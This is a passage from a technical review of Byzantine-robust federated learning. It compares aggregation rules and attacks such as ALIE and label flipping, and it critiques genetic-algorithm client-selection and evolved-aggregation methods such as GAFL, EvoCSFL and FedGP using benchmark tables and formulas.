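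Multi-Krum was popular for years before it had a bound of this kind. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, say theirs is the first proof that it is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy* had already stated a related result for the version with the extra neighbour. For 50 clients and 10 attackers, the formulas from Bareilles and colleagues put the smallest valid $\kappa$ between 1.5 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum when it averages 40 updates. Both ranges are well above the limit of 0.33, but they overlap, so they don't prove that Multi-Krum is better in this case.

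A bound on one round matters because of its effect on the final model. If each client sends its exact gradient (the direction in which its loss rises fastest), Allouah and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta) \rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*)}{T}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss of the honest clients, $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\hat\theta$ is the final one, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $L$ measures how quickly gradients can change. A gradient of zero means training has settled. $G^2$ limits how far the honest clients' gradients differ from their average. The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, but the first doesn't. If the honest clients have identical data, $G$ is zero and the attackers can only delay training. If the data are non-IID, the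 attackers can cause a permanent error. An earlier result that Allouah and colleagues cite shows that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $(b/n)\,G^2$.

They also propose a fix called nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying a rule such as Krum or the median, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-b$ updates closest to it, including itself. This reduces $\kappa$ to order $b/n$, which is the best possible.

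### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires an honest majority. If half the clients send 0 and the other half send 1, either half could be the honest one, and no rule can return both values.

A majority across the whole federation isn't enough if the server samples a few clients per round. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, point out that with one client per round, training is safe only if every sampled client is honest. If 10% of clients are malicious, the chance of that over 100 rounds is about 0.003%. For larger samples they give a sufficient size. To keep the number of attackers within a budget of $\hat b$ in every one of $T$ rounds, with probability at least $p$, it is enough for the server to sample

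$$\hat{n} \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\left(T/(1-p)\right)}{D(\hat b/\hat n,\; b/n)}$$

clients per round, where $D$ measures how far the budgeted share of attackers is from the true one. Take 1,000 rounds, a 99% chance of success and a budget of 40% attackers per sample. If 10% of all clients are malicious, 40 clients per round are enough. If 30% are malicious, the formula asks for about 510, which is easy with millions of phones and impossible with 50 hospitals.

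The server also has to know a bound on the number of attackers. If client 3 in the example also sent −4.0 while the server still trimmed one value from each end, the trimmed mean would be −0.67. Setting $b$ too high is safer but discards more honest updates. The median's guarantee also depends on $b$, even though its formula doesn't contain it. Yang and Imam note that the number of attackers is often unknown and have tried to estimate it from the distances between updates. Their first estimator tended to underestimate the number when attackers sent extreme values, so the attackers could influence the estimate.

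Finally, the honest clients must not differ too much. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's result points in roughly the right direction on average, but only if honest updates are IID and their typical error is small compared with the true gradient. By their formula, the gradient must be at least 4.2 times the typical error with five clients and one attacker, and nearly 20 times with 50 clients and 10 attackers. Gradients shrink as a model approaches its best parameters, so the condition is likely to fail late in training.

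### Attacks that stay within the normal spread

Being close to the honest average doesn't ensure that the model improves. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers that send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1 but the median of all five values is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. The median's squared error is 1.5 times the honest variance. With two attackers among five clients, the best possible $\kappa$ is 2, so even the strongest guarantee allows an error this large.

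Attackers can be harder to spot than those in that example. *Fall of Empires* proposes an attack in which all the attackers send the same vector, a scaled and reversed copy of the honest average. Suppose 20 of 43 clients do this, which is within Krum's limit. Each client's score then covers its 21 nearest neighbours. An attacker is at distance zero from the 19 other attackers, so only two distances add to its score, while all 21 add to an honest client's. If the attackers stay reasonably close to the honest updates, Krum selects one of them, because it treats close agreement as evidence of honesty.

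Another attack, called ALIE (for "a little is enough"), shifts every parameter slightly. The attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values and send

$$w_{\text{mal}} = \mu - z\sigma$$

The original method for choosing $z$ is based on how many honest clients must have more extreme values than the attackers for the attackers to control the median. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, a majority is 26, so the attackers need only two such clients. If honest values are normally distributed, $z$ can be about 1.4. Ten attackers would need 16 such clients, which limits $z$ to about 0.25. Non-IID data increases $\sigma$, so the same $z$ does more damage.

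### How the rules perform in benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues compared all five rules. The figures below are averages over IID and non-IID data and over two ways of training. The first two columns show the model's accuracy under update poisoning. The last two show how often data-poisoning attacks produced the answer the attacker wanted.

| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
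|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |

On MNIST, every rule except the median did worse than plain averaging against update poisoning. Beating only Krum in such a test is therefore weak evidence for a new defence. The median did best even though its theoretical $\kappa$ is the weakest of those listed above, so worst-case bounds are a poor guide to average results. Against data poisoning, the order nearly reversed. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan blocked most attacks on CIFAR-10, and the median blocked barely more than plain averaging did.

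The number of attackers may explain some of the poor results on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues tested up to 24 attackers among 50 clients, one more than Krum can tolerate and more than twice Bulyan's limit. Krum's accuracy fell by about 35% as the number of attackers rose from 5 to 24.

Non-IID data weakens all five rules. On MNIST with one local step per round, average accuracy under update poisoning was lower with non-IID data than with IID data, falling from 91.9% to 52.3% for the median, from 72.6% to 39.8% for the trimmed mean and from 70.4% to 45.5% for Krum. The drop was smaller for FLTrust, which has clean data to compare updates with, from 95.4% to 88.3%.

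Some of the loss comes from the rules themselves, because they discard honest clients with unusual data. Data-poisoning attacks usually have little effect on overall accuracy, yet on CIFAR-10 with one local step per round, Krum's accuracy under these attacks fell from 72.6% with IID data to 44.6% with non-IID data. The median lost less than six points and plain averaging lost about 11. Keeping more updates can help a lot. In the non-IID tests on CIFAR-10 with several local passes per round, Multi-Krum averaged 71.5% accuracy under update poisoning, compared with 57.5% for Krum.

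Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, ran a harsher test with ten clients, three of them malicious. The attackers could see the honest updates, knew the rule in use and tuned the strength of ALIE against it. For the non-IID case, the data was much more skewed than in the tests by Zhang and colleagues (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, compared with 0.5). Every rule except plain averaging also had nearest neighbour mixing to help it. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 when clients took ten local steps per round and used momentum, which smooths each client's updates over time:

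| Rule | IID, no attack | IID, ALIE | Non-IID, no attack | Non-IID, ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85.1% | 78.6% | 69.9% | 23.6% |
| Median | 85.2% | 80.6% | 76.9% | 15.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 85.0% | 80.9% | 77.0% | 11.3% |
| Krum | 84.9% | 79.9% | 70.1% | 18.8% |

With IID data, the three robust rules held up well but were only slightly better than plain averaging. With non-IID data, they nearly all collapsed, and plain averaging was the least bad of the four. Even with IID data, ALIE reduced all three robust rules to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, when training used one local step per round and no momentum.

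Ergisi and colleagues had a reason to choose conditions in which the older rules fail, because they were testing a rival rule of their own, which scored 57.2% in the non-IID ALIE test. But the median also fails on data that hasn't been artificially divided. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each client holds real people's writing, ALIE with six attackers among 20 clients cut the median's accuracy from 88.3% to 5.4% when clients used no momentum. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the median's accuracy fell as the number of attackers rose, from 51.3% with two to 32.0% with four and 17.5% with six. All three attacker counts are within the median's theoretical limit.

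When honest clients differ this much, even a crude attack can make a robust rule perform worse than plain averaging. Under sign flipping, in the same non-IID setting as the table above, plain averaging reached 64.0%, the median 58.7% and Krum 39.6%. In another sign-flipping run, Ergisi and colleagues found that an honest update was sometimes closer to an attacker's update than to another honest update.

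## Which genetic client-selection methods have been tested, and against what?

A genetic algorithm can use information that robust aggregators lack, such as accuracy on labelled data, so it might be able to tell a hospital with unusual data from an attacker. But most researchers who have used genetic algorithms to select clients wanted to make training faster or less resource-intensive, and few have tested their methods against an attacker.

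### A threshold on training accuracy

One early proposal, GAFL (Genetic Algorithm Federated Learning), does aim at security. *A Federated Learning Framework against Data Poisoning Attacks* introduced it to keep poisoned data out of training. Each participant first trains a model on its own data and reports the training accuracy, the share of its own examples that the model classifies correctly. The server then runs a genetic algorithm to find an accuracy threshold, using a score that rewards the quality and quantity of the data let in. Ordinary federated learning then uses only the data above the threshold.

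Zhai and colleagues report that training accuracy was 7.45% higher with GAFL than with plain federated learning on Fashion-MNIST, and 8.18% higher on CIFAR-10. They name no attack for these figures. In their published replies to reviewers, they call any data below the threshold malicious. By that definition, GAFL can never miss an attacker or wrongly reject an honest client. A real test would plant a known number of poisoned examples and count how many the threshold removed, but the headline figures include no such count.

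Training accuracy is also a misleading way to compare GAFL with plain federated learning, because dropping badly classified data raises the average even if the model is no better. If a model classifies 90% of the examples correctly at four clients and 50% at a fifth, and all five have the same amount of data, the average is 82%. If the server drops the fifth client, the average for the same model rises to 90%.

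The effect of moving the threshold fits this explanation. One reviewer pointed out that raising GAFL's chosen threshold by 10% increased training accuracy, and lowering it by 10% reduced it. Zhai and colleagues replied that a stricter threshold lets in better data, which may be true, but the three thresholds could rank in the same order even if the shared model never improved. Accuracy on a separate test set would be much better evidence. GAFL also had the highest combined score of the versions compared, but the algorithm chose its threshold to maximise that score, so this was guaranteed if the search worked.

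The first version of the GAFL paper didn't compare the method with any existing defence. Zhai and colleagues said they had added a comparison after a reviewer objected. They may have compared it with PDGAN, the only other defence in the paper's list of abbreviations. *PDGAN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also uses an accuracy threshold, but fixes it in advance and needs no genetic search. The server uses a generative network to reconstruct training data from the updates, then measures each participant's accuracy on that data, so it doesn't have to rely on accuracy figures that participants report.

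GAFL relies on the accuracy that clients report, so an attacker who reports 99% will pass any threshold below that, regardless of its data. A reviewer called it "impractical and flawed" to expect malicious participants to follow the algorithm honestly. Zhai and colleagues replied that they assume honest reporting, as most papers on federated learning do, and would consider dishonest participants in future work.

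Even with honest reports, some attacks would probably get through. If a client relabels all its 7s as 1s, its labels are wrong but consistent, so a network trained on them can reach high training accuracy. Random labels are harder to learn, so GAFL is more likely to catch them. GAFL also runs its genetic algorithm only once, before the federated rounds begin, so a client could pass the check with clean data and then send poisoned updates in every round. The server would average them in.

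### Finding the threshold without a genetic algorithm

As with any acceptance threshold, the server can find the best cut-off by trying them all. With $n$ accuracies there are at most $n+1$ outcomes, from accepting none to accepting all $n$. A program can sort the accuracies from highest to lowest, start with everything rejected, accept one item at a time and keep a running total of the score. For 50,000 images, it checks 50,001 totals, and the highest always gives the best threshold.

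GAFL's scoring rule makes the problem easier still, although Zhai and colleagues give two different versions of the rule in their replies to the reviewers. In both, a rejected item scores −1. In the first version, an accepted item with accuracy $A$ scores

$$2(A - 1)$$

with accuracy written as a fraction. This is never positive, so the formula may contain a misprint. In the second version, an accepted item scores +2 if the model classifies it correctly and −2 if not. For a client with accuracy $A$, the average score per example is

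$$2A - 2(1-A) = 4A - 2$$

Accepting a client is worthwhile when doing so scores more than −1, the score for rejecting it. The break-even accuracy is 50% in the first version and 25% in the second. Each client's score depends only on its own accuracy, so the server can set the threshold at the break-even point without a search.

Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data have accuracies of 95%, 90%, 85%, 40% and 20%. There are six possible outcomes:

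| Threshold | Clients accepted | Total score, first version | Total score, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Between 90% and 95% | 1 | −4.1 | −2.2 |
| Between 85% and 90% | 2 | −3.3 | 0.4 |
| Between 40% and 85% | 3 | −2.6 | 2.8 |
| Between 20% and 40% | 4 | −2.8 | 3.4 |
| Below 20% | 5 | −3.4 | 3.2 |

The first version accepts three clients and the second accepts four. The difference matters for security because a 25% threshold is very lenient. With ten equally common classes, random guessing gets 10% right, so a model that has learned only a little from bad data could pass.

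### Selecting clients for speed

Kang and Ahn's method, FLOwGA, favours large updates from clients with low communication overhead. They tested it on Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, each holding images from at most four of the ten classes. Clients with more data had lower overhead in one scenario, while overhead and data size were unrelated in the other.

Kang and Ahn compared FLOwGA with FedAvg and CMFL. In CMFL, each client compares the direction of its update with that of the previous global update, and withholds the update if the two differ too much. Over 100 rounds in the first of two scenarios, FLOwGA's total communication cost was 41,843, compared with 56,112 for FedAvg and 133,433 for CMFL. FLOwGA reached the highest accuracy for a given communication cost in both.

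Much of the improvement came from finding low-cost clients. As training went on, the cost per round halved and the best fitness roughly doubled. None of the clients was malicious. Kang and Ahn contrast their fitness function with a reputation score that other researchers designed to exclude unreliable clients.

Two different methods share the name FedCSGA. *Optimizing Client Selection in Federated Learning Base on Genetic Algorithm* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents the older one. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the genetic algorithm maximises a weighted sum of the number of clients and the model's accuracy, within a time limit. All clients have to train in advance so that the server can estimate the accuracy.

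Rewarding the search for selecting more clients makes it less likely to drop honest ones, but the reward applies to malicious clients too. If each extra client counts for as much as one percentage point of accuracy, the search will keep an attacker that lowers accuracy by half a point.

*FedCSGA* (Haider, Kundroo and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to handle uneven data and uneven devices together. The accompanying code, from nclabteam, compares client-selection methods across different data distributions and degrees of unevenness. *Fitness Driven Evolutionary Federated Learning* (2025) also presents an evolutionary method for clients with uneven data. A method that handles slow devices and unusual data may still fail against a malicious client.

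### EvoCSFL

Lin and colleagues didn't test EvoCSFL against malicious clients. Their paper's title includes the phrase "efficient and robust", but they use "robust" to mean that training copes with non-IID data and with differences in speed and energy use.

Lin and colleagues score a group of clients $S$ with the formula

$$M(S) = P(S) \cdot \left(\frac{L}{T(S)}\right)^{\alpha\,[T(S) > L]} \cdot \left(\frac{E}{Q(S)}\right)^{\beta\,[Q(S) > E]}$$

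Here $P(S)$ is the model-performance term, $T(S)$ is the time the slowest client takes to train and communicate, and $Q(S)$ is the most energy any one client uses. $L$ and $E$ are the time and energy limits. Each square bracket equals 1 if the group exceeds the limit and 0 if it doesn't, so there is no penalty within the limits. With $\alpha = 1$, taking twice the allowed time halves a group's score.

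In each round, EvoCSFL chooses a group in four steps:

1. Three existing methods each propose 100 groups of ten clients. FedAvg chooses at random, TiFL sorts clients by training time, and Oort prefers clients with high loss and short training times.
2. The server scores the 300 groups using each client's record from its last training session. A client with no record gets the average of those that have one.
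3. The server trains a surrogate model on half of these groups, together with some from earlier rounds, to predict the score of any group.
4. A genetic algorithm starts from the remaining groups and searches for 150 iterations, using the surrogate's predictions as the fitness.

The surrogate is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network that processes the items in a list one at a time and updates a running summary after each one. EvoCSFL averages these summaries over the list of client IDs and turns the result into a predicted score. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the GRU explained 86% of the variation in the scores. An LSTM, a similar but more complicated network, explained 83%, and a simpler interpolation method explained 64%.

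The search settled after about 150 iterations with ordered crossover, but it hadn't settled after 300 with one-point crossover, which often repeats a client within a list.

The main experiments used 100 clients, ten of them per round. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1):

| Method | How it selects clients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AFL | Past loss | 50.78% |
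| FedAvg | At random | 52.93% |
| TiFL | Groups with similar training times | 56.15% |
| FedRank | Short trial training and a learned ranking | 59.11% |
| Oort | Loss, training time and past participation | 61.02% |
| FedGCS | Gradient-based search over groups | 61.62% |
| EvoCSFL | Genetic search with a surrogate | 63.31% |

EvoCSFL also trained 2.37 times as fast as FedAvg and used 38% as much energy. But other methods achieved most of its gain in accuracy. EvoCSFL was about ten points more accurate than FedAvg, and Oort, which ranks clients without a genetic search, was about eight points more accurate.

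The closest rival, *FedGCS* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024), also learns from groups proposed by older methods, but it represents them as points in a continuous space and searches that space by gradient descent. EvoCSFL's lead of 1.69 points is small compared with the effect of its own settings. When Lin and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 4, which penalises slow clients more heavily, accuracy fell to 60.42%, below both FedGCS and Oort. FedGCS was also slightly ahead on IID data from CINIC-10, another image collection, with 69.09% to EvoCSFL's 68.76%.

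Lin and colleagues justify the genetic algorithm partly by describing client selection as NP-hard, which means no known fast method always finds the exact answer. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten clients from 100, but maximising the paper's score is much easier than checking every one, provided the server calculates the score from the clients' latest records, as it does for the 300 proposed groups.

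The performance term is an average with one term per client, and the penalties depend only on the slowest client and the one that uses the most energy. The server could therefore find the best group of ten by trying every pair of time and energy limits drawn from the clients' own values. For each pair, it would discard every client above either limit and take the ten with the highest performance terms. One pair will match the longest time and highest energy use in the best group, so the ten clients chosen for that pair will score at least as well as that group. With 100 clients, there are at most 10,000 pairs. EvoCSFL's genetic algorithm makes about 45,000 predictions and can't guarantee finding the best group.

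The surrogate might still be useful if it could predict how clients' scores will change, since it also learns from earlier rounds. Lin and colleagues' experiments don't isolate this benefit, because when they removed the surrogate, they also removed the genetic search, and the server took the best of the groups already proposed. A fairer test would compare EvoCSFL with an exact search that uses the latest records.

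### A fitness function that rewards high loss

The bigger problem for security is EvoCSFL's performance term:

$$P(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} |D_j| \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D_j|}\sum_{k \in D_j} \mathrm{Loss}(k)^2}$$

Here $D_j$ is client $j$'s training data and $\mathrm{Loss}(k)$ is the model's loss on example $k$. A higher loss means a worse prediction, yet it increases the score. If a client has 100 examples and the loss on each is 0.5, the client contributes

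$$100 \times \sqrt{0.5^2} = 50$$

If the loss on each is 3, the contribution is

$$100 \times \sqrt{3^2} = 300$$

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a loss of 0.5 means the model gives the correct label a probability of about 61%, and a loss of 3 means a probability of about 5%.

When all clients are honest, it makes sense to prefer those with high loss, because the model still has a lot to learn from them. Such a client may well be the children's hospital that a robust aggregator would discard. But the model will also have a high loss on flipped labels, because if it recognises a 7 that the client has labelled as a 1, it gives the client's label a very low probability.

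This suggests that EvoCSFL could favour poisoned clients, though that is an inference from the formula, not a test result. The inference also depends on when a client measures its loss. Flipped labels should produce a high loss before local training, but the loss could be low afterwards because the client's own model may have learned the false labels.

Squaring the losses makes a few bad examples count for a lot. Suppose a client has 90 examples with a loss of 0.5 and adds a backdoor trigger and a false label to ten more, each with a loss of 6. Its contribution is

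$$100 \times \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5^2 + 0.1 \times 6^2} \approx 196$$

This is almost four times that of the client with clean data, although only a tenth of the examples are poisoned. The advantage should shrink as the shared model learns the backdoor, because the loss on the poisoned examples will fall, but by then the attack will have worked.

The time penalty may not stop such a client. If a group of ten clients contributing 300 each takes twice the allowed time, its score falls from 300 to 150, which is still three times the score of a group that finishes on time and contributes 50 each. If ten of 100 clients were malicious, a random choice of ten would include one attacker on average, but a fitness function that rewards high loss could, in the worst case, select all ten attackers.

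An attacker could also get a high score without poisoning any data, by reporting a false loss or overstating how many examples it has.

### Tests with unreliable clients

Chahoud and colleagues' work deals with malicious clients more directly. Their earlier scheme, *ON-DEMAND-FL* (Chahoud, Sami and colleagues, 2023), turns nearby devices into clients when federated learning needs more of them. The server sends each device a container, a package with all the software needed to take part. In experiments with data from the Mobile Data Challenge, the scheme gave the server more data to train on and reduced the number of rounds it had to discard.

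Recruiting unknown devices also makes it easier for attackers to join. *Trust Driven On-Demand Scheme for Client Deployment in Federated Learning* (Chahoud, Mourad and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a trust score for each client and uses a genetic algorithm to select clients. The server updates the trust scores over time, lowering the score of any client it flags as malicious. The containers allow the server to monitor whether clients follow the agreed procedure.

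The abstract of the journal version (2025) reports that the scheme identifies and isolates harmful clients in simulations and reduces the number of dismissed rounds. These results are useful for a system that recruits strangers' devices, but they don't measure how accurate the shared model is under a particular attack, such as label flipping or Min-Max. They also don't show how much the genetic algorithm helps. The trust score separates good clients from bad, so simply choosing the most trusted clients might protect the server just as well.

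Monitoring the procedure also has limits. A client with flipped labels runs the agreed software correctly, but on wrong data. A container runs on the client's own device, so an attacker with full control of the device can usually alter what happens inside it. If a client can register again under a new name, a low trust score may not keep it out for long.

Khan and Goodridge (2024), in *Swarm Intelligence-Driven Client Selection for Federated Learning in Cybersecurity applications*, report tests under what they call adversarial noise. They compared nine search methods modelled on animals and other natural processes, including particle swarm and grey wolf optimisation. The task was intrusion detection, and each client's fitness was

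$$w_1 \times \text{accuracy} - w_2 \times \text{false positive rate} + \frac{w_3}{\text{response time}}$$

The clients' figures were synthetic, with accuracy from 50% to 100%, false positive rates from 0% to 20%, and response times from 0.1 to 1 second. With equal weights, speed would count for far more than accuracy, so an attacker could score highly just by responding quickly. A client with the worst accuracy and false positive rate but the fastest response would score $0.5 - 0.2 + 10 = 10.3$, compared with $1 - 0 + 1 = 2$ for a client with perfect accuracy, no false positives and the slowest response.

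As with Kang and Ahn's fitness function, sorting clients by score would find the best group, so any search method that works properly will find the same clients.

For the adversarial test, Khan and Goodridge added noise to the clients' accuracy figures at levels of 0.25 and 0.5, which imitates unreliable measurements rather than poisoned updates. Grey wolf optimisation did best of the nine swarm methods, with a final accuracy of 0.90 at the lower noise level and 0.87 at the higher one. The worst method had 0.79 and 0.76. The comparison did not include random selection or any robust aggregator.

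The figures are also questionable. The results for non-IID data are identical to those for fixed client participation in every cell, even where one experiment used 10 clients and the other 15. In all 90 rows of results, recall (the share of real intrusions detected) is exactly 0.01 below accuracy, and the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, is exactly 0.01 below recall. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce these patterns, so the results deserve little weight.

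### The tests side by side

The table lists the main tests. The accuracy figures aren't comparable across rows, because the tasks and measures differ.

| Method | What the fitness or selection rewards | Attack tested | Baselines | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAFL | Quality and quantity of data above an accuracy threshold | None named with the headline results | Plain federated learning, and a defence added after review | Training accuracy 7.45% higher on Fashion-MNIST and 8.18% higher on CIFAR-10 |
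| FLOwGA | Large updates at low communication cost | None | FedAvg, CMFL | About 25% lower communication cost than FedAvg over 100 rounds |
| EvoCSFL | High loss, with penalties for exceeding time and energy limits | None | FedAvg, AFL, TiFL, Oort, FedRank, FedGCS | 63.31% accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-10, compared with 52.93% for FedAvg |
| Trust-driven On-Demand scheme | Efficient client selection, combined with trust scores | Malicious clients in simulations, with no attack named in the abstract | None named in the abstract | Fewer dismissed rounds |
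| Grey wolf selection | High accuracy, few false positives and fast responses | Noise in the clients' accuracy figures | Eight other swarm methods | Accuracy of 0.90 and 0.87 at the two noise levels, on synthetic data |

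## Does evolving the aggregation rule protect the model?

FedGP replaces averaging with a formula that the server evolves anew in every round, whereas GAFL, FLOwGA and EvoCSFL select clients or data and keep the averaging step unchanged. FedGP is one of the few evolutionary methods tested against planted attackers. It kept its accuracy under noise, flipped labels and flipped signs, while the accuracy of plain averaging collapsed. But the three methods it was compared with were all designed for honest clients, so the results don't show whether FedGP protects a model any better than a simple median would.

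### How FedGP builds a formula

A FedGP tree combines the clients' models one parameter at a time, using eight functions. With clients 2, 3 and 5 from the earlier example proposing 1.2, 0.8 and −4.0, they give:

| Function | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | C2 + C3 | 2.0 |
| Difference | C2 − C3 | 0.4 |
| Product | C2 × C3 | 0.96 |
| Protected division | C2 ÷ C3 | 1.5 |
| Mean | mean(C2, C3, C5) | −0.67 |
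| Median | median(C2, C3, C5) | 0.8 |
| Absolute value | abs(C5) | 4.0 |
| Protected square root | root(C2) | 1.10 |

Here are two small trees:

```
     mean                  mean
    /    \                /    \
  C1     mean           C1     median
        / | \                  / | \
      C2  C3  C4             C2  C3  C5
```

The tree on the left leaves out client 5. Clients 1 and 4 both propose 1.0, so the inner mean and the result are both 1.0. The tree gives client 1 half of the total weight and clients 2, 3 and 4 a sixth each.

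The tree on the right includes the attacker, client 5, but limits its influence. The median of 1.2, 0.8 and −4.0 is 0.8, and averaging that with client 1's value gives 0.9. Whatever client 5 sends, the median stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so the result stays between 0.9 and 1.1.

FedGP's trees contain no numerical constants, so a client's weight depends on where it appears in the tree and how often. For example, mean(C1, C1, C2) gives two thirds of the weight to client 1. Pacioni and colleagues plan to add constants in future work.

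To score a tree, the server applies the formula to the clients' models and measures the resulting model's accuracy on validation images from every class. *FedAvgen* (2025) also uses a genetic algorithm in the aggregation step, but it searches over the model's weights instead of formulas. It reports slightly better precision than FedAvg.

### Results without attackers

FedGP began as a proposal without experiments. In *Towards a Meaningful Communication and Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2025), Pacioni, Fernández De Vega and Calvaresi planned to test its resilience to malicious clients and compare it with nine other methods, including Zeno, a defence that scores each client's update on validation data.

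The first experiments, also in 2025, included no attackers and compared the method only with FedAvg. Pacioni and colleagues used PathMNIST, a collection of 107,180 small images of colon tissue in nine classes. They gave 10% of the data to the server to train a starting model and divided the rest among five clients. They varied the batch size, the time between aggregations, the number of trees and whether the data was IID, and repeated each of the 24 configurations 30 times.

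In every comparison Pacioni and colleagues plotted, FedGP was more accurate than FedAvg. With non-IID data, FedGP's combined model was also more accurate than the best client's own model. But the version of FedAvg they used ignores dataset size, so a client with very few images counts as much as a client with thousands. They chose it for privacy, because clients don't have to disclose how much data they have to the server. Weighting clients by dataset size might have made FedAvg a stronger baseline.

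They also printed one of the evolved formulas, a combination of means and medians, and pointed out that it discards client 3. It uses only clients 1, 2 and 4, so it discards client 5 as well. All five clients were honest, so the search had found a formula that scored well while ignoring two of them. That may be harmless if the other three cover the same kinds of tissue, but in a real federation client 5 might be a children's hospital with data the others lack.

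Later in 2025, Pacioni, Muller and colleagues, in *Genetic Programming in Federated Aggregation*, added two rivals, FedProx and FedNova. FedProx adds a penalty to each client's training:

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

This keeps the client's model $w$ close to the shared model $w_t$, and a larger $\mu$ keeps it closer. The server still averages the results. FedNova corrects for the number of training steps each client took, so a client doesn't gain influence just by training longer.

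The new experiments again had five honest clients, but only five repetitions. They added PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 5,856 chest X-rays that the model has to classify as normal or showing pneumonia. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | PathMNIST, IID | PathMNIST, non-IID | PneumoniaMNIST, IID | PneumoniaMNIST, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 78.8% | 62.2% | 82.2% | 75.7% |
| FedProx | 77.1% | 66.0% | 83.1% | 74.7% |
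| FedNova | 77.2% | 67.8% | 81.3% | 70.5% |
| FedGP | 79.7% | 78.4% | 86.8% | 88.9% |

With non-IID data, FedGP led by more than ten points on both datasets, and its accuracy varied much less between repetitions. On PathMNIST, the standard deviation was 3.6 points for FedGP and 12.1 for FedAvg. With IID data, FedGP's lead on PathMNIST was small and not statistically significant.

Pacioni and colleagues conclude that the non-IID gains were significant on both datasets, and their tests support this except for the difference between FedGP and FedProx on PathMNIST. That difference had a p-value of 0.062, just above the usual limit of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.) With five repetitions, even a 12-point lead can fail to reach significance when one method's results vary widely.

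Both 2025 studies use accuracy on "the test dataset" as the fitness, and neither describes a separate set of images for the final results. If the same images served both purposes, FedGP's figures are somewhat too high, because the server chose each formula for its score on those images. This alone probably doesn't explain a lead of more than ten points.

### The tests with attackers

The 2026 resilience study by Pacioni and colleagues was the first to test FedGP against malicious clients. It compared FedGP with FedAvg, FedProx and FedNova on PathMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Either one or three of the ten clients were malicious, and they added Gaussian noise, flipped labels or flipped signs. These six attack scenarios and a comparison run without attackers make seven scenarios per dataset.

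Pacioni and colleagues made the data non-IID by cutting each class into 30 pieces and dividing the pieces unevenly among the clients, using a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.2. Here the parameter controls how many pieces each client receives. In other studies it controls the mix of classes, so their values of 0.1 and 0.5 aren't directly comparable with this one. The researchers divided the data again for each of the ten repetitions, so the results don't depend on a single division.

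Clients trained for 15 epochs (passes over their data) and sent their models to the server every three epochs, giving five rounds of aggregation. In each round, FedGP evolved a population of 50 trees for ten generations, using accuracy on a fixed validation subset as the fitness.

Pacioni and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves and describe them in words:

- Under Gaussian noise, FedAvg and FedProx fell almost to random guessing with just one noisy client, and FedNova did only slightly better.
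- Label flipping did less damage. FedAvg and FedProx lost more accuracy as the number of malicious clients rose, and FedNova became less stable.
- Under sign flipping, one malicious client was enough to make FedAvg and FedProx collapse. FedNova got worse as the number of attackers grew.

In all these cases, FedGP stayed close to its accuracy without an attack, even with three malicious clients.

The statistical tests support the comparison with FedAvg and FedProx. Pacioni and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods repetition by repetition. With ten repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is $2/2^{10}$, or about 0.002, which occurs only when one method wins every time. FedGP beat FedProx in all ten repetitions of all 14 scenarios, and beat FedAvg in all ten repetitions of 11 of the 12 attack scenarios.

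The results against FedNova are more mixed. These are the p-values:

| Scenario | PathMNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.232 | 0.049 |
| Gaussian noise, 1 client | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Gaussian noise, 3 clients | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Label flipping, 1 client | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| Label flipping, 3 clients | 0.014 | 0.105 |
| Sign flipping, 1 client | 0.037 | 0.049 |
| Sign flipping, 3 clients | 0.004 | 0.002 |

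FedGP had the best average rank in every scenario, but in two of them its lead over FedNova was not significant. One was PathMNIST without an attack, where its lead had been significant in the 2025 experiments with five clients. The other was Fashion-MNIST with three label flippers.

Pacioni and colleagues report that the pairwise differences under sign flipping had p-values below 0.005, but their table lists 0.037 and 0.049 for FedNova with one attacker.

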